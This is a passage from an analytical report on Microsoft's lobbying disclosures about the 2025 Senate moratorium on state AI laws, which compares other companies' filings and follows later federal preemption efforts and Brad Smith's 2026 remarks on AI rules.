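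Microsoft may have wanted senators to narrow the moratorium to frontier models, or it may have been content with a much broader ban. Cruz was still revising the text when the Guardian published Humphries's statement on June 24, so Microsoft had a good opportunity to ask for a narrower ban. Humphries described the kind of preemption Microsoft would support, but he did not publicly ask senators to change the moratorium.

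## Microsoft's lobbying filing and its position since the vote

In its *Lobbying Report* (2025), the quarterly Senate filing for April to June 2025, Microsoft disclosed lobbying on the 2025 budget bill, but only on its tax provisions. The company signed the filing on July 21, three weeks after senators removed the moratorium. Microsoft spent $2.57 million on federal lobbying that quarter, according to Quiver Quantitative, a website that tracks corporate lobbying.

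Microsoft sorted its lobbying under 13 subject headings. The computer industry heading has nearly 40 entries, including "Issues related to Artificial Intelligence (AI), including Facial Recognition". Other entries name funding for the federal AI Safety Institute and bills on AI research, intimate images and digital replicas of people. None mentions the moratorium, preemption or state laws. The budget bill, H.R. 1, appears only under taxation. The Senate had tied the moratorium to BEAD, the broadband grant programme, but Microsoft's telecommunications heading covers robocalls, undersea cables and network security, not broadband grants.

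Fred Humphries, who had stated Microsoft's position on preemption in June, is one of 12 lobbyists named under the computer-industry heading. Microsoft named him under all 13 headings, including one for a high-speed rail project, so the filing shows that he was a registered lobbyist that quarter but not which AI issues, if any, he raised.

### What the form leaves out

On the form required by the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, filers report their total spending to the nearest $10,000, the general subjects and specific issues they lobbied on, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and the names of their lobbyists. They don't have to report what position the lobbyists took, which senators they spoke to, when they did so, or how much they spent on each issue. Microsoft's $2.57 million covers everything from visas to corporate tax, so readers can't tell from the report how much of it was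 spent on AI.

A company's report also leaves out lobbying by its trade associations, which file their own reports, as do outside lobbying firms. INCOMPAS, the association that campaigned most openly for the moratorium, hired the law firm Venable, whose *Lobbying Registration* (2025) lists AI policy among the issues. Two of the three lobbyists it names had worked for committees that handled the moratorium, one for House Energy and Commerce and the other for Senate Commerce. The registration took effect on April 1, but Venable signed it on July 24, after the vote. Congress.wiki, a site that summarises lobbying filings, describes INCOMPAS as lobbying on AI rules "considered in budget reconciliation".

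A registration must name any other organisation that both contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and helps to run it. Venable named none, but this doesn't rule out a role for Microsoft. The lobbying part of Microsoft's INCOMPAS dues was $6,200 for all of fiscal 2024, so the company would probably have fallen below the threshold.

Congress.wiki lists AI among the issues that two outside firms, Polaris Government Relations and Stewart Strategies and Solutions, have handled for Microsoft. Stewart's work included broadband deployment, which the Senate's moratorium provision also covered. But the site's summaries do not show that the firms did this work in spring 2025, so they are evidence only that Microsoft had other channels to Congress on these subjects.

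### How other companies reported the same bill

Other companies' filings for the quarter show how much the wording could vary. Axios (2025) reported the sums for all of them except Microsoft.

| Company | Spending, April–June 2025 | How it listed the budget bill |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $2.57 million | Tax provisions only |
| Amazon | $4.5 million | Under taxation only |
| Google | $3.2 million | As budget reconciliation, with no provision named |
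| Meta | $5.8 million | Under the computer industry, with no provision named |
| Anthropic | $910,000 | "Provisions related to artificial intelligence" |

Amazon's *Lobbying Report* (2025) is the closest to Microsoft's. It lists AI safety and research under consumer issues and the budget bill under taxation. It also mentions broadband access and the 2021 infrastructure law that created BEAD, but Amazon had reasons unrelated to the moratorium to follow broadband policy, and the same entry covers satellite communications.

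Meta's *Lobbying Report* (2025) is more consistent with lobbying on the moratorium. Meta listed the budget bill under the computer industry, together with "continued conversations on Artificial Intelligence" and several child-safety bills, rather than under its separate tax heading. Google's entry, which Quiver Quantitative reproduced, named the whole bill and did not indicate which parts mattered to the company.

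Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2025) was the most explicit, naming the bill's AI provisions. The company's lobbying spending had risen from $360,000 the quarter before. Its chief executive had publicly criticised the moratorium, so someone searching the filings for companies that lobbied on these provisions would find an opponent first. The form does not show which side a company took.

### Why the missing mention proves little

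Anthropic named the AI provisions in its filing, so Microsoft could have done the same. Instead, Microsoft limited its entry on the bill to tax, which Google and Meta did not do. This suggests that Microsoft's own staff did not lobby on the moratorium, but the evidence is weak because the company's general entry on AI was broad enough to cover a conversation with a senator about state AI laws.

The lists of issues are also partly old text. Microsoft's 2025 report still listed the EU–US Privacy Shield, a data-transfer agreement that the European Union's highest court had struck down in 2020. Microsoft's *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed in July 2026, repeats that entry and the one on the tax provisions of the budget bill, which had been law for a year. Google's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 also still names that bill. Companies may have had reasons to keep discussing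 how the government applied the new tax law. But whoever drafts these reports seems to reuse much of the previous quarter's wording and could easily miss a provision that appeared in May and was gone by July.

Some contacts with Congress do not appear in the reports. Brad Smith's Senate testimony of May 2025 is absent because testimony at a hearing does not count as lobbying under the act, and Microsoft did not list him as a lobbyist. Companies can also change what they have to report. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Finds Workaround for Lobbying Rules That Omits Big Bosses* (2025), the nonprofit Tech Transparency Project found that Google and its parent company used an internal reorganisation to leave senior executives' lobbying out of their disclosures, though this finding concerns only Google.

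Humphries's June 24 statement is better evidence than the filing of what Microsoft's lobbyists were doing. Humphries, the head of the company's Washington operation, had a prepared position on preemption a week before the vote, so his team probably mentioned it to at least one Senate office. The statement does not show which kind of preemption they would have asked for.

The spending figures do not settle the question either. Minkin's *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes, Big Tech's Lobbying*, an analysis for the advocacy group Issue One, blamed "Big Tech" for the moratorium but gave no evidence specific to Microsoft. It put the company's lobbying spending for the first half of 2025 at $5.2 million, only 2 percent more than a year earlier. Spending then fell to $2 million in the third quarter, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).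 One would expect a fall after July if Microsoft had been working on the moratorium, but also if it had been working on the bill's tax provisions, as it reported.

### Later attempts at preemption

The campaign against state AI laws continued after the Senate vote. Minkin wrote that within weeks President Trump was preparing orders to withhold federal AI funds from states with restrictive laws. The orders resembled the Senate's broadband condition but would not need a vote in Congress.

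In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, as WLF (2026), a business-friendly legal foundation, recounted. Supporters of preemption tried to put it into the annual defence bill, which attracts unrelated measures because Congress reliably passes it. The House did not include preemption, according to eco, a German internet industry association.

Microsoft sells software and cloud services to the Defense Department and routinely lobbies on the defence bill. Its reports of July 2025 and July 2026 both list that year's version of the bill, along with the department's adoption of AI. So even an explicit mention of the defence bill in a Microsoft filing would not show that the company had lobbied for preemption.

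In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard—not 50 discordant State ones". The phrase resembles Humphries's warning about 50 conflicting approaches, but that is no sign that Microsoft influenced the order, because nearly everyone who favoured preemption talked about 50 states.

Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories During First Year* said the order "imposed a moratorium on AI regulation", which overstates its effect. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order. The task force that Issue One also described can sue states, but it has to persuade a court that federal law or the Constitution already forbids the state's law. The proposed 2025 moratorium would have spared companies that uncertainty because Congress would have barred enforcement.

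Meanwhile, states had begun to pass the kind of law that Humphries wanted Congress to override. California enacted SB 53, a safety and transparency law for developers of frontier models, in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Even Microsoft's narrow version of preemption would have displaced both laws.

The White House set out a legislative framework in March 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. WLF described it as the latest attempt at preemption and said it would create a nationwide regulatory framework for AI. The moratorium would not have done that, so the draft is closer to what Smith had told senators he wanted. Whether it suits Microsoft would depend on whether it overrides more than the frontier-model laws Humphries had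 in mind.

Microsoft's lobbying report for April to June 2026 covers the weeks when the draft came out. It includes a new entry, "AI Legislation", and lists bills on AI fraud, government data for AI and children's use of chatbots. It does not list the Great American AI Act or any other preemption bill. The new entry is general enough to cover the draft, but it does not show whether Microsoft supported or opposed the draft.

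A year after the Senate's vote, federal preemption rested on an executive order and a draft bill. Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws, and states could keep enforcing theirs unless a court stopped them. WLF, writing in June 2026, thought preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved. The attempt to avoid the Senate's 60-vote threshold through budget reconciliation had already failed. Obernolte and Trahan's partnership across party lines in the House was a start on such a compromise, but a bill would still need far more support to reach 60 votes in the Senate.

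### Smith's complaint about missing rules

In July 2026 Smith criticised the federal government's approach to AI, telling Fortune at a United Nations summit on AI that the country had "regulation without transparent or complete rules" (Nolan 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*). He added that businesses could not plan without such rules.

Smith was reacting to two government interventions the month before. The Commerce Department had used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two of its most capable models, citing a cybersecurity risk. Officials then pressed OpenAI to delay the public release of a new model family and give early access only to partners the government had vetted. The administration had set up a voluntary review of new models in June but had published no standard for either decision. By the time Smith spoke, one of Anthropic's models was available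 again and OpenAI was about to release its new models.

Smith thought the government was right to act on an urgent security risk, and he agreed that frontier models need assessment before release. But he complained that the only tool it had was an export control, which was meant for something else. He wanted rules that were not "heavy-handed" but had "enough of a touch" to do what was needed.

The call for assessment is closer to the pre-release reviews he favoured in his May 2025 testimony than to the licences he requested in 2023. Throughout the three years he wanted a federal role in checking the most capable models, but his views varied on how much power the checker should have.

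Smith also gave a commercial reason for wanting clear rules. He said foreign customers would not buy American technology unless they were confident that the supply would continue, and politicians in Europe and Canada had taken the withdrawal of Anthropic's models as a warning about depending on American companies. He argued that they had misread it, since the government had wanted the model off the American market too. That explanation is unlikely to reassure foreign customers, such as hospitals, that have just lost access to a system they use.

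The interview, as Nolan reported it, did not touch on state laws or preemption. Smith complained about Washington and did not blame the states for the uncertainty. His remarks can be read as support for a federal law on frontier models, which would supply the rules he found missing. Such a law could also override state laws on the same subject, as Humphries had proposed, but Smith could want better federal rules and still want to leave California's and New York's laws in force.

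### Lobbying spending in 2026

Microsoft spent $2.39 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quiver Quantitative, and $2.69 million in the second, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The second-quarter total was about 5 percent more than Microsoft spent in the quarter of the moratorium fight. Over the same year, Anthropic's quarterly spending more than doubled, to the $1.97 million reported in Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

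Issue One gave a higher figure for Microsoft in that quarter, about $3 million. Its total for 2025 was also higher, at $10.1 million. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, a DeepLearning.AI article drawing on Bloomberg, put that total at $9.36 million. Issue One did not explain its method, but it may have added the fees that outside firms reported separately. By its count, Microsoft's lobbying spending fell 2 percent from 2024 to 2025, the year of the moratorium, the defence-bill attempt and the executive order.
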